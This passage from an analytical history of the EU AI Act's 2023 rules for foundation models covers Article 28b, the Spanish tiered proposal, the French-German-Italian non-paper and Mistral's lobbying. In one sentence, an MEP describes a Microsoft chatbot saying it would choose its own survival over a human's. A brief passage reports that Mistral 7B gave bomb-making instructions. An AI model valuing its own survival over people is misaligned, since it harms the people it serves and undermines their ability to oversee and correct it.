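Parliament did not classify foundation models as high-risk, the outcome LAION had feared most, but it kept open-source models within Article 28b. Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal, told the plenary that open-source developers would have room to experiment "without being buried in paperwork". That was optimistic for developers of open-source foundation models, who would still have to comply with Article 28b.

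In June 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University measured how far existing models were from complying with the draft. They gave each of ten models up to four points on each of twelve requirements that they could check from public information, for a maximum of 48. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, came first with 36 points. GPT-4 got 25, and Luminous, from the German start-up Aleph Alpha, got 5. Corporate Europe Observatory, summarising the study, notes that many models did especially badly on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

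BLOOM's score suggests that open developers could meet many of the draft's requirements, though BLOOM was a large collaboration and a small team of volunteers might have struggled. The study measured how much developers published, not how safe their models were, so a developer could have earned full marks for accurately describing a dangerous model. The twelve requirements did not include corrigibility, and it is unclear how anyone could have scored it from public documents.

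Some companies doubted that they could comply. Sam Altman said in May that OpenAI would try to, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat.

### Comparing the dates

The pause letter could have inspired only the parts of Article 28b that the negotiators wrote after late March. News reports and a note by the law firm Bird & Bird give dates by which some of the wording was in the draft.

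| Wording | In the draft by | Before the pause letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of performance, predictability, interpretability and safety | 14 March (Meyer) | Yes |
| Record of risks that the developer cannot reduce | 14 March (Meyer) | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the training data | 14 March (Meyer) | Yes |
| Disclosure of copyrighted training material | 17 April (Coulter and Mukherjee) | No |
| Corrigibility | 11 May at the latest (Bird & Bird, *Committees to vote on Compromise Amendments*) | Unclear |

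Most of the wording that sounds like AI safety research is therefore older than the letter. Meyer's March newsletter item did not list corrigibility, but the item was short and the word may well have been in the draft already. The letter calls for AI that is safe and interpretable, among other qualities, but does not use the word "corrigible". The copyright duty is the only one that the rapporteurs clearly added after the letter.

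These dates are evidence that the duties did not come from the letter, but they are not evidence against AI safety research as a source. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying on general-purpose AI since at least 2022, and others may have suggested the same ideas to the rapporteurs in private.

The statement on extinction came after the committee vote, and the vote shares show no sign that it won support for the text in the plenary. Of the members who voted or abstained, 82% supported the text in committee in May and 80% in the plenary in June. The comparison is rough, since disagreements about facial recognition also affected the plenary vote.

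### What members said about extinction

The plenary debate of 13 June took place two weeks after that statement. Of the 57 people who spoke, ten mentioned extinction, the open letters, a pause, or similar warnings from scientists and company heads, according to the verbatim record (European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023)). Speakers spent far more of the debate on whether police should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places.

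Benifei opened by mentioning the alarms about human extinction and said they often came from the same large technology companies that had created the systems. He said Parliament had meanwhile prepared a concrete answer to existing risks rather than hypothetical future ones. He described the new rules for systems like ChatGPT as a way to obtain transparency and reduce discrimination and illegal content. This is strong evidence of how one of the two main authors wanted people to understand Article 28b, although a rapporteur seeking a large majority also had reason to avoid the more controversial argument.

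Tudorache used the companies' fears to argue for regulation. He said it was the right time to regulate because self-regulation was not enough, and that digital giants were now "fearing their own products". He also said generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". But he described the rules for foundation models in terms of responsibility for the content they generate and openness about copyrighted material. Thierry Breton, for the Commission, said the EU had not waited for such appeals before acting and that the law was not a pause. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, said there would be no pauses or moratoria and recommended a more optimistic view.

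Alexandra Geese, a German Green, came closest to using extinction as an argument for rules on models. She cited a 2022 survey in which, as she put it, half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, she said, and this was why aviation had safety rules. She argued that the Act needed procedures to make large generative models safe, in addition to rules for particular high-risk uses. Her example of the danger, however, was a present harm, a flood of disinformation and deepfakes that could damage democracy.

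Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, quoted the pause letter at greater length. She repeated its warning about digital minds that even their creators could not control, and ended by saying that Europe must not risk losing control of its civilisation. But the provisions she praised were the duty to label AI-generated content and the bans on social scoring, biometric identification and manipulation, and none of those bans would prevent the kind of loss of control she had described.

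Three members outside the main groups used the warnings to support regulation in general. Milan Uhrík, a Slovak independent, described a Microsoft chatbot that had said it would choose its own survival over a human's, and asked colleagues to take the scientists' warnings seriously. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, citing the call for a moratorium, thought the Act still left a danger of AI developing out of control. She hoped other advanced countries would also adopt strict rules. Alessandro Panza, from the far-right ID group, mentioned the concerns of Musk and Altman but also warned against burdening small companies with too many rules.

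Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, argued that the law should focus on a technology's intended use and "not on the technology itself", a position that would have undermined Article 28b. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI is an existential threat, but pointed out that people had created nuclear weapons and committed genocide without AI, and reasoned that the danger came from people. A person can therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and still prefer use-based regulation. Andrews's argument works better for deliberate misuse than for an AI that acts against everyone's intentions.

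No speaker mentioned corrigibility, and none cited extinction to defend a particular duty in Article 28b. Members do not always give their real reasons in plenary speeches, which last only a minute or two and often address voters at home, and private conversations in April may have been different. But if fear of extinction had been the main reason for the article, at least one of the members who drafted it would probably have argued for it on that basis. After the vote, Benifei again gave a different explanation, calling ChatGPT a "wake-up call" in the S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*.

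### Three studies of how Parliament talked about AI

Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the recurring stories in parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 about who causes problems, who solves them and who benefits. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, the German research institute where Goldmann works (unconnected to the Center for AI Safety), these stories remained largely the same even after ChatGPT's release. Parliament kept describing AI as something that promises benefits and that politicians can govern through coordinated rules.

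Goldmann and Plümer's finding is compatible with the drafting history, in which ChatGPT delayed a committee vote and led Tudorache to change his mind. MEPs said both before and after ChatGPT's release that good rules would make AI trustworthy, but afterwards they extended the rules to foundation models. ChatGPT could therefore affect Article 28b without changing what MEPs said regulation would achieve. The finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that catastrophic-risk arguments came to dominate Parliament's thinking, since a belief that AI might escape human control would fit badly with MEPs' confidence in regulation.

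In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in how people discussed risk, particularly around ChatGPT's rise and the introduction of the AI Act. They combined automated text analysis with close reading of EU policy documents and media articles. The themes that stood out were cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education about AI, and the consequences of risks that occur at scale. Unequal computing power is a matter of industrial policy, and the last theme could include catastrophes but also covers ordinary bias that reaches millions of users.

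Kajava and colleagues describe a shifting discussion and Goldmann and Plümer a stable one, but both may be right because they studied different things. The list of risks people mention can change within months while the underlying story stays the same, and journalists probably reacted to ChatGPT faster than the people writing parliamentary reports. Because Kajava and colleagues included the media and other EU documents, their results cannot show what MEPs in particular believed.

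In *General-Purpose AI regulation*, Palaskas is combining document analysis with a survey of people involved in the AI Act and interviews with selected MEPs, parliamentary staff, officials and civil society representatives. His preliminary finding is that Parliament's negotiators presented general-purpose AI as a systemic risk for which upstream developers should be accountable. The negotiators drew on input from civil society and on Parliament's earlier resolutions on digital ethics, and worried about how opaque the models were.

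This method can reveal motives that never appeared in a public document, which the other two studies cannot do, but it depends on memory. "Systemic risk" became a central term of the Act only in December 2023, and neither Article 28b nor the recitals that explain it contain the phrase. People looking back on the spring of 2023 may therefore describe their earlier views in the vocabulary of the final law. Even if the finding holds up, it would still support fairness between firms and concerns about opacity more than extinction risk as the reasons for Article 28b, because the influences that Palaskas names are older than the open letters.

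## The tiered proposal of October 2023

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. She called the threats from AI "very real" and said the technology was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated.

Most of her proposals were international or voluntary. She wanted scientists, companies and independent experts to assess AI's risks and benefits in a global panel like the IPCC, which summarises climate science for governments. She wanted AI companies to commit voluntarily to the principles of the AI Act before it took effect, and pointed out that seven companies had already accepted voluntary safety rules in the United States. She also proposed letting AI start-ups train their models on the EU's supercomputers.

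Commission President von der Leyen called the AI Act "a blueprint for the whole world" and wanted Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible, but she did not ask for any new duties in it. She used the extinction warning as a reason to hurry and to work with other countries, and did not connect it to the rules for foundation models. In the same speech, she promised proposals towards cutting companies' reporting obligations by a quarter.

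### From one list of duties to three tiers

Less than three weeks later, at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested treating some foundation models more strictly than others, according to press reports summarised in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). All developers would follow good practices such as documentation and testing, and some would also face evaluations or outside audits. Open Future noted that this resembled its own July proposal, which it had written to support open-source AI and open science, not to address extinction risk.

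Tiers were also an obvious compromise between Parliament, which wanted duties for every foundation model, and the Council, whose 2022 position tied duties to high-risk uses. Most developers would have light duties, and a few would have heavier ones.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, worked out the details in a note to the other governments dated 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The note described possible compromises for the next trilogue, on 24 October, but contained no legal wording yet. Shortly before that meeting, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (Fleming-Jones, 2023) reported that one of Parliament's rapporteurs counted foundation models among the three main obstacles to a deal.

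The presidency proposed basic duties for all foundation models and additional duties for two groups: "very capable" foundation models and general-purpose AI systems used at scale. A system here means a finished product such as ChatGPT, so a company that made both a product and its underlying model could have both sets of additional duties.

The basic duties were mostly about information. Before releasing a foundation model, the developer would evaluate it with standardised tests and document the model, its training and the results of internal red-teaming. After release, the developer would inform the firms that built on the model and let them run their own tests. If someone warned of a problem, the authorities could demand the documentation. The presidency, like Parliament, justified these duties by the needs of downstream firms.

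The proposal defined very capable models as those whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Because nobody could reliably measure such abilities, the presidency suggested using training compute instead. It gave no figure in FLOP, but the threshold would be the amount of compute that experts expected the best models of 2024 and 2025 to need, so it was aimed more at future models than at GPT-4.

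A developer whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, which would presume the model was very capable unless the developer could show otherwise. In exceptional cases, the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable, for example after scientists had warned about it. The presidency mentioned two other possible measures: the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications other firms had built on the model.

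Before releasing a very capable model, and again when retraining it, the developer would have to let outside red-teamers approved by the AI Office look for weaknesses and send the Office their results. The developer would also need a system for assessing and reducing risks, including systemic ones. After release, independent auditors or researchers would carry out regular checks organised by the Office, which could suspend a model as a last resort.

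The presidency asked the auditors to check whether the developer had met its transparency duties, but not whether the model was safe enough to sell. It also admitted that knowledge of systemic risks was still developing, and left the methods for assessing them to a voluntary code of conduct that the developers would draw up and the Commission would endorse.

The threshold for general-purpose systems used at scale was either 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users in the EU. The presidency put both figures in brackets as provisional. Providers of these systems would also need outside red-teaming and a risk-management system. A company that rented another firm's model and turned it into a chatbot with 50 million European users would have these duties even though it had not trained the model. It could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the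 risks that come with wide adoption.

The best available estimate of how many companies the stricter rules might affect came from a similar plan, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into its top tier, for cutting-edge models, and about 14 into the tier below, including six that were also in the top tier. It put the number of companies providing generative AI systems at more than 400. Corporate Europe Observatory later applied the figure of ten to the presidency's very capable models and named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the providers. But The Future Society had published its estimate three weeks before the Spanish note, using its own criteria. Because the presidency wanted a threshold based on future models, the number could well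 have been smaller at first.

### What happened to Parliament's duties

Under Article 28b, a small laboratory and OpenAI would have had the same general duties. The presidency kept some of these duties for all developers, reserved others for the most capable or most widely used AI, and dropped several.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Spanish presidency, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and information for downstream firms | All foundation models | All foundation models |
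| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Very capable models and systems at scale |
| Testing by outsiders | One suggested method for all foundation models | Compulsory for very capable models and systems at scale |
| Summary of training material | Generative models, for copyrighted material | All foundation models, for training content in general |
| Checking training data for bias | All foundation models | Not in the note |
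| Interpretability and corrigibility | All foundation models | Not in the note |
| Reducing energy use | All foundation models | Not in the note |

These rules were much lighter for most developers but stricter in one important respect for the most capable models, which would have to undergo external testing. The presidency also wanted to close part of the loophole in the Council's 2022 text by requiring providers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions to detect and prevent those uses as well.

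### Catastrophic risk or help for smaller firms?

The presidency's reason for singling out very capable models resembles a catastrophic-risk argument. The presidency wrote that models with particularly high or poorly understood capabilities deserved "heightened attention in view of possible systemic risk", such as a risk to life or public health at large, or massive disinformation that damages democracy. Developers would thus have duties because nobody fully knew what their models could do, even if the models had not yet caused harm.

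The presidency did not mention extinction or loss of control. It came closest when it suggested safeguards against the "misuse or autonomous use" of a system to produce harmful output. The duties it proposed were also tied to putting a model on the market, so a developer that used a dangerous model only internally would apparently have had none.

People worried about catastrophic risks were asking the negotiators for something similar but somewhat stricter. In *RCG Position Paper*, written for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI, Bas (2023) proposed a separate category for "frontier models" that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. He suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which seven existing models exceeded. Independent experts would test whether such a model could deceive people or copy itself and adapt without human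 help. Bas also wanted to keep Article 28b's requirement of corrigibility for these models. The presidency was also interested in compute and outside testing, but its proposal included neither corrigibility nor tests for particular dangerous abilities. Bas's paper is dated October 2023 without a day, so it may have appeared too late to influence the Spanish note.

There is also good evidence of a wish to spare smaller firms. The presidency wanted to avoid a "disproportionate burden, especially on smaller actors", although it wrote this about dividing risk management between models and the systems built on them. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) pointed out that the stricter duties would mainly affect the leading developers, most of which were not European. The cost of training explains why. *A law for foundation models*, an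 article on the OECD's AI policy website, reported that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train and that only a few large technology firms, or start-ups they financed, would probably be able to build the most sophisticated models. A high compute threshold would therefore spare almost every European developer without mentioning nationality or company size.

Neither motive alone explains the proposal. To help small firms, the presidency could have exempted them by size, as France had proposed in 2022, but under its proposal a start-up that trained a very capable model would have had the same duties as Google. The proposal also counted users, which the presidency would have had little reason to do if it had only feared catastrophes, since a model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous even with a single user.

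User numbers make more sense for disinformation and illegal content, which do more damage the more people they reach. The thresholds also came from existing EU law. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses the same figures, 10,000 business users and 45 million end users, to identify dominant online platforms. The presidency based its approved red-teamers on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act, organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. That law already required the largest platforms to assess systemic risks and pay for independent audits. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) also found elements of both laws in the compromise that followed in December.

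Catastrophic-risk arguments probably help explain why a model's capability became a reason for heavier duties. Kutterer writes that warnings from respected researchers, and evidence that larger models could gain abilities unpredictably, had made regulation seem more urgent. The wish to spare smaller firms and the need for a compromise with the Council better explain why the duties for all other models shrank. Concern about catastrophic risk and the wish to spare smaller firms also supported each other. Bas argued that tiers would relieve smaller providers, and that rules for only a handful of companies could be stricter.

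### Objections from companies

Microsoft accepted the idea of focusing on the most capable models but wanted the rules to apply only to them. Microsoft's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a paper of 11 September, had described the provisions on foundation models as especially important. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft wanted at that stage to delete the references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. In an updated paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Less capable models would then have had no duties, not even documentation.

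Corporate Europe Observatory sees the date of this paper as clear proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge, because the press reported the Spanish tiers only on 17 October. Microsoft may well have had good sources, but it could also have reached the same position by reading public websites. Open Future had written about the Commission's two-tier idea on 3 October, and The Future Society had published its own tiers before that.

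Google was more critical. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), it asked the negotiators to reject the tier for general-purpose systems at scale, and not, as Corporate Europe Observatory writes, the tier for advanced models. Google preferred to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models. If the negotiators insisted on an additional tier, Google wanted it to depend on how models performed in tests, and voluntary codes to settle the details.

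Google used its comparison with cars to criticise the thresholds for compute, training data and users. It thought regulators should rely on something like crash tests "instead of assessing details of their production". It argued that two models can use the same amount of compute when only one of them has had careful data checks and safety testing. Smaller models were also improving quickly, partly because developers could train them to imitate larger ones. And a system with few users might have large effects if those users made decisions in critical sectors.

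Google was right that compute does not measure safety, but the presidency wanted to use it to decide which models outsiders should test. A rough measure can be good enough for that, especially if developers can contest the result. Google's comparison with cars is also hard to reconcile with its opposition to compulsory outside testing, since carmakers in the EU need a public authority's approval before they can sell a new type of car. Google objected that there were no settled standards for such testing and too few qualified testers, and that the same testers might see the secrets of competing companies.

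Google argued against using user numbers as a criterion, writing that the presence of harmful capabilities drives risk, "not scale alone". It also thought the Act should remain open to risks that did not depend on a particular use, even if nobody could specify them yet. Both points support the premise of model-level duties, although Google wanted a voluntary code to deal with such risks.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, rejected the tiers entirely. CCIA Europe's *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023), a letter to Spanish officials and three MEPs, called this kind of unequal treatment "competition-motivated" and a "penalty for success". It argued that a small company could also cause huge damage and that thresholds would discourage European firms from growing. The letter is weak evidence of what the presidency intended,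 because the association had an interest in making the rules look like protectionism.

The presidency's proposal won only limited support from smaller European firms. The German start-up Aleph Alpha, two other companies and an industry association set out their position in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), published on the day of the trilogue. They did not oppose tiers in principle, but feared higher costs and delays and found even the basic duties unclear. They also claimed that compute showed only that a model was large and did not otherwise correlate with capability. This claim was too strong, since Google conceded that larger models tended to be more capable if their design, training method and data stayed the same, and Bas cited research that found a strong correlation between compute and performance.

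The Forum and the three companies wanted to divide models by openness instead. Developers that published their models, risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties, while closed models would need outside red-teaming and independent audits. This might have helped European open-source developers, but it would have done little about catastrophic misuse, because no outsider would have had to test an open model before release.

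By the end of the trilogue on 24 October, agreement on a tiered approach seemed likely, according to Kohn and van Neerven, and Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. The presidency presented a draft on 5 November, days after the G7 had published a code of conduct for AI developers and governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. The negotiators still disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. Four days later, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for any foundation model.

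## The French, German and Italian non-paper of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy rejected the Spanish presidency's tiers on 9 November 2023, about two weeks after Parliament and the Council had seemed close to agreeing on them. France and Germany had led the resistance, arguing that the rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral, a French start-up that develops language models. On 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting with the other negotiators. One of them, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, later said he would have put the AI Act's chances at that moment at 10% or less. He told IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, that by the following Wednesday he again saw an even chance that it would pass before the next European election.

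The Council adopts most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half of that population, so they needed only one more government to block a deal. Table.Media's *AI Act: MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023) predicted that there would be no qualified majority for binding rules. Time was also short, because the last trilogue of the year was set for 6 December and the European Parliament election was due in June 2024.

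On 15 November Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said the negotiators could perhaps break the deadlock by leaving foundation models out of the Act and regulating them through a new EU body and later implementing acts. He added that this was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The option was close to the Council's 2022 position. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper with their alternative.

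### Self-regulation with one compulsory document

Italy, France and Germany based *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* on the principle that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems, the products that people can use for specific purposes, but not the foundation models inside them. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the Act would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

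For the models themselves, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only mandatory part was the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits. It could include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security. The governments took these examples from what companies already published.

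An AI governance body could help to write guidelines and check how developers used the model cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code of conduct, and the body would make suspected breaches public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period of unspecified length if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and had not corrected reported breaches. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of a sanctions system.

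Because the governments tied any future sanctions to transparency, a developer could have released a dangerous model without much legal risk as long as it described the danger honestly. If red-teamers had found that a model gave useful help with making a pathogen, the developer would have had to report this in the model card. A code of conduct might also have called for a fix before release, but the governments proposed no penalty for ignoring it. Under the Spanish plan, by contrast, outsiders would have tested the most capable models before release, and the AI Office could have suspended a model as a last resort.

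The three governments did not address the catastrophic-risk argument or mention extinction, loss of control or mass casualties. The closest they came was to write that codes of conduct should protect foundation models "against abuse". They also stated, without giving a reason, that the risks lie in applications "rather than in the technology itself", which contradicts a premise of the case for model-level duties.

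All three governments knew the catastrophic-risk argument. At the start of the month, they had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also suggested that the codes of conduct could follow the principles of the G7's Hiroshima process. In its own code, the G7 asks developers to consider whether a model could copy itself or help people make biological or nuclear weapons. The three governments may have believed that such voluntary commitments dealt with extreme risks well enough.

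### Models and their uses

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for the governments' principle in more detail. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote on 16 November, in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Mensch compared foundation models to the programming language C. Criminals can write malicious software in C, but governments ban the software and protect networks rather than regulate the language. He saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

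Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), the German industry association's statement in support of the non-paper, added that a model's developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of everything others build on it. It also objected to basing the tiers on a model's size, which Bitkom did not consider a measure of risk.

The Future of Life Institute answered that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models and therefore treat the models themselves as products. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) addressed a comparison similar to Mensch's, between general-purpose AI and a hammer that anyone can misuse, and likened this reasoning to the slogan that guns don't kill people. The Institute conceded that people are responsible, but argued that restrictions on how companies develop and distribute a technology can still limit the damage people do with it. It also argued that few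 other products can give someone instructions for writing malware, building weapons or spreading pathogens.

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in the autumn of 2023 without any moderation. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that the model could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and comparable models from Meta and Google refused to do. "It was not a mistake," said Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. He thought that companies that make applications should be responsible for their safety, and that model developers such as Mistral should provide the tools for adding safeguards.

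Mensch's division of labour works well when a bank builds a customer service chatbot, since the bank has every reason to add the safeguards. But it does not work when someone downloads the model to misuse it, because no responsible company is then deploying the model and adding safeguards. The comparison with the programming language C is also weak in this case, because a programming language does not explain how to build a bomb.

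However, people could find bomb instructions long before language models existed, so Mistral 7B may have added little to the danger. The Institute's argument is stronger for models that can provide information people could not easily find elsewhere. It therefore supports the Spanish tiers more than Parliament's uniform rules.

A group of scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote to the German government on 28 November. According to a summary of their letter in Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, they argued that only the developer of a foundation model can deal fully with its inherent risks, because nobody else has access to the training data, the design of the safeguards and the likely weaknesses. They added that if the developer did not reduce these risks, nobody would, and the safety of millions of people could suffer. Their argument answers Bitkom only in part,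 because a developer may know its model better than anyone and still fail to foresee what a hospital or a police force will do with it. Both developers and the organisations that use their models therefore need duties.

Human rights groups also opposed the non-paper, though some of their arguments were not about models. In *EU* (2023), Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the Act, pointing to discrimination in surveillance, policing, welfare and border control. These harms are serious and already occurring, but they come from particular uses of AI, most of which the three governments were willing to regulate, so her statement supports finishing the Act more than it supports including foundation models in it.

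The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* relied more on future dangers. The Centre said that frontier models could pose serious risks and that political leaders needed to prepare for systems that "start to outsmart humans". It criticised the non-paper because it would regulate everyday applications and small businesses but let the few large developers of the most powerful models regulate themselves.

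### Who would pay for compliance

Companies had been warning about costs since June, when some 150 business leaders and a few academics published *Artificial Intelligence: Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde*, an open letter against the version of the Act that Parliament had just adopted. They wrote that developers of foundation models would face disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, which might drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw, leaving a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

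LAION had already raised the problem of compliance costs for open-source developers. The economic argument is sound because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. If an outside audit cost €1 million, a figure invented for illustration, it would use up about 1% of the €105 million that Mistral raised in its first weeks, but a negligible share of Google's budget. Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

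The scientists who wrote to the German government argued instead that exempting the models would hold back innovation, because the small and medium-sized companies that build applications could not afford the liability and compliance costs of using an unsafe model. The researcher Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the three governments were shifting all these costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of public agencies and smaller firms.

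The German AI Association (2023), an ally of the three governments whose chairman had signed the June letter, partly agreed. In its statement of 30 November, it supported regulating applications and opposed the tiers. But it admitted that firms using foundation models far outnumber the firms developing them, that many of these users are small, and that without good documentation they would face a liability risk they could not manage. It expected some customers to turn to the richest developers, which could promise to cover their legal costs, further entrenching those developers' market power. The association therefore wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for developers, whereas the governments had proposed self-regulation.

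*The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) covered a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. More than two-thirds supported regulating foundation models, and more than 80% wanted companies that create AI models to be liable for damage. Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned the poll. The poll described the alternative to company liability as "shifting the blame" to small businesses and users, which few people would choose.

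The cost argument was stronger against Parliament's uniform rules than against the tiers, which would mainly have required most developers to provide information. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* argued that such rules need not put open-source developers at a structural disadvantage. No European start-up yet had a model capable or widely used enough to fall under the heavier duties.

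Mistral hoped to compete with Meta and Google, so it had reason to worry about obligations it might face later. But a company that can afford to train one of the world's most capable models can probably also afford outside tests. Daniel Privitera, who heads the German research centre KIRA, argued in an interview with Table.Media (2023) that strict rules on the strongest models were in Europe's own interest, because Europe would suffer if it let developers in the United States write their own rules.

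### Rules that nobody had tried

The governments' objection to "un-tested norms" was probably their best argument. In 2023 researchers did not agree on how to measure the dangers of a foundation model, and Parliament had acknowledged that methods for outside auditing were still being developed. A test written into law too early might measure the wrong thing for years. Bitkom wanted thoroughness before speed, and pointed out that companies were still unsure how to interpret the EU's data protection law five years after it took effect. The German AI Association could see no clear and durable criteria for identifying the most dangerous models.

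The signatories of the June letter had also written that "we know very little about the real risks". They therefore wanted the law to contain only broad principles, and an expert body to work out the details and keep adapting them. But the English version calls safety testing before the release of new models one of the "requirements that must be enforced", which goes further than anything in the non-paper. The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), only calls safety tests an important matter that must of course be examined. It also says that Parliament's rules would very probably drive companies abroad, while the English version says they "could".

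The critics replied that self-regulation would not produce better knowledge. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that developers already used them widely, so requiring them would change little. Developers fill in the cards themselves, and describing a bias does not remove it. No one could enforce a voluntary code either. The Institute recalled that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. Atomium, a European organisation for science and democracy, warned the leaders of the three countries that self-regulating companies "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns", as Davies reported. Germany's data protection authorities also appealed for binding rules, Table.Media reported on 30 November.

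Voss, who had earlier resisted the high-risk label for ChatGPT, also rejected the non-paper. According to Meyer, Voss argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If he was right, the non-paper's approach differed from the Act mainly in whether anyone could enforce the standards.

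How much the lack of tested methods should matter depends on the harm. The governments' proposed observation period suits harms that the EU can correct later, such as biased answers about job applicants, but not a harm that could kill millions of people, because the EU would be waiting for repeated breaches when the first might be the disaster. The three governments did not argue that such disasters were too unlikely to plan for.

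Immature methods also did not justify avoiding outside testing altogether, since testing a few models each year under a flexible code, as the Spanish plan allowed, would have been one way to improve the methods.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The non-paper served the interests of two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that their lobbying "tipped the scales".

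Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been President Macron's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022. He later told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that he had co-founded the company, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in summer 2023 and put him in charge of EU relations. O wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also started the June 2023 letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg.

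All three founders who ran Mistral signed that letter, along with executives from Siemens, Renault, Carrefour and Heineken. So did Yann LeCun of Meta, who disagreed with Hinton about the danger of AI. Most of the companies did not develop foundation models. They may have wanted cheaper and better models to use, or been worried about European industry in general. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Aleph Alpha, did not sign the letter.

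O had held a different view in government. In 2022 he said at a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe and the United States ended up with different rules. He was still in office that May, when the French presidency proposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI. By November 2023 France was leading the opposition to such duties. The most obvious change was that it now had a promising developer of its own. This is strong evidence that industrial policy mattered, though ChatGPT had also changed governments' view of the stakes.

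Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The group also says that his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, publicly criticised him, saying that former officeholders should stay out of politics in their old field.

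Mistral had 22 employees at the time, but its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after the company was founded. They also attended a dinner with Macron. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the AI company Dust, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and heard "the highest instance of the state" announce it the next. His remark shows how closely the president listened to start-ups, but it does not prove that they wrote his position on the Act, because Polu did not say what the announcement was.

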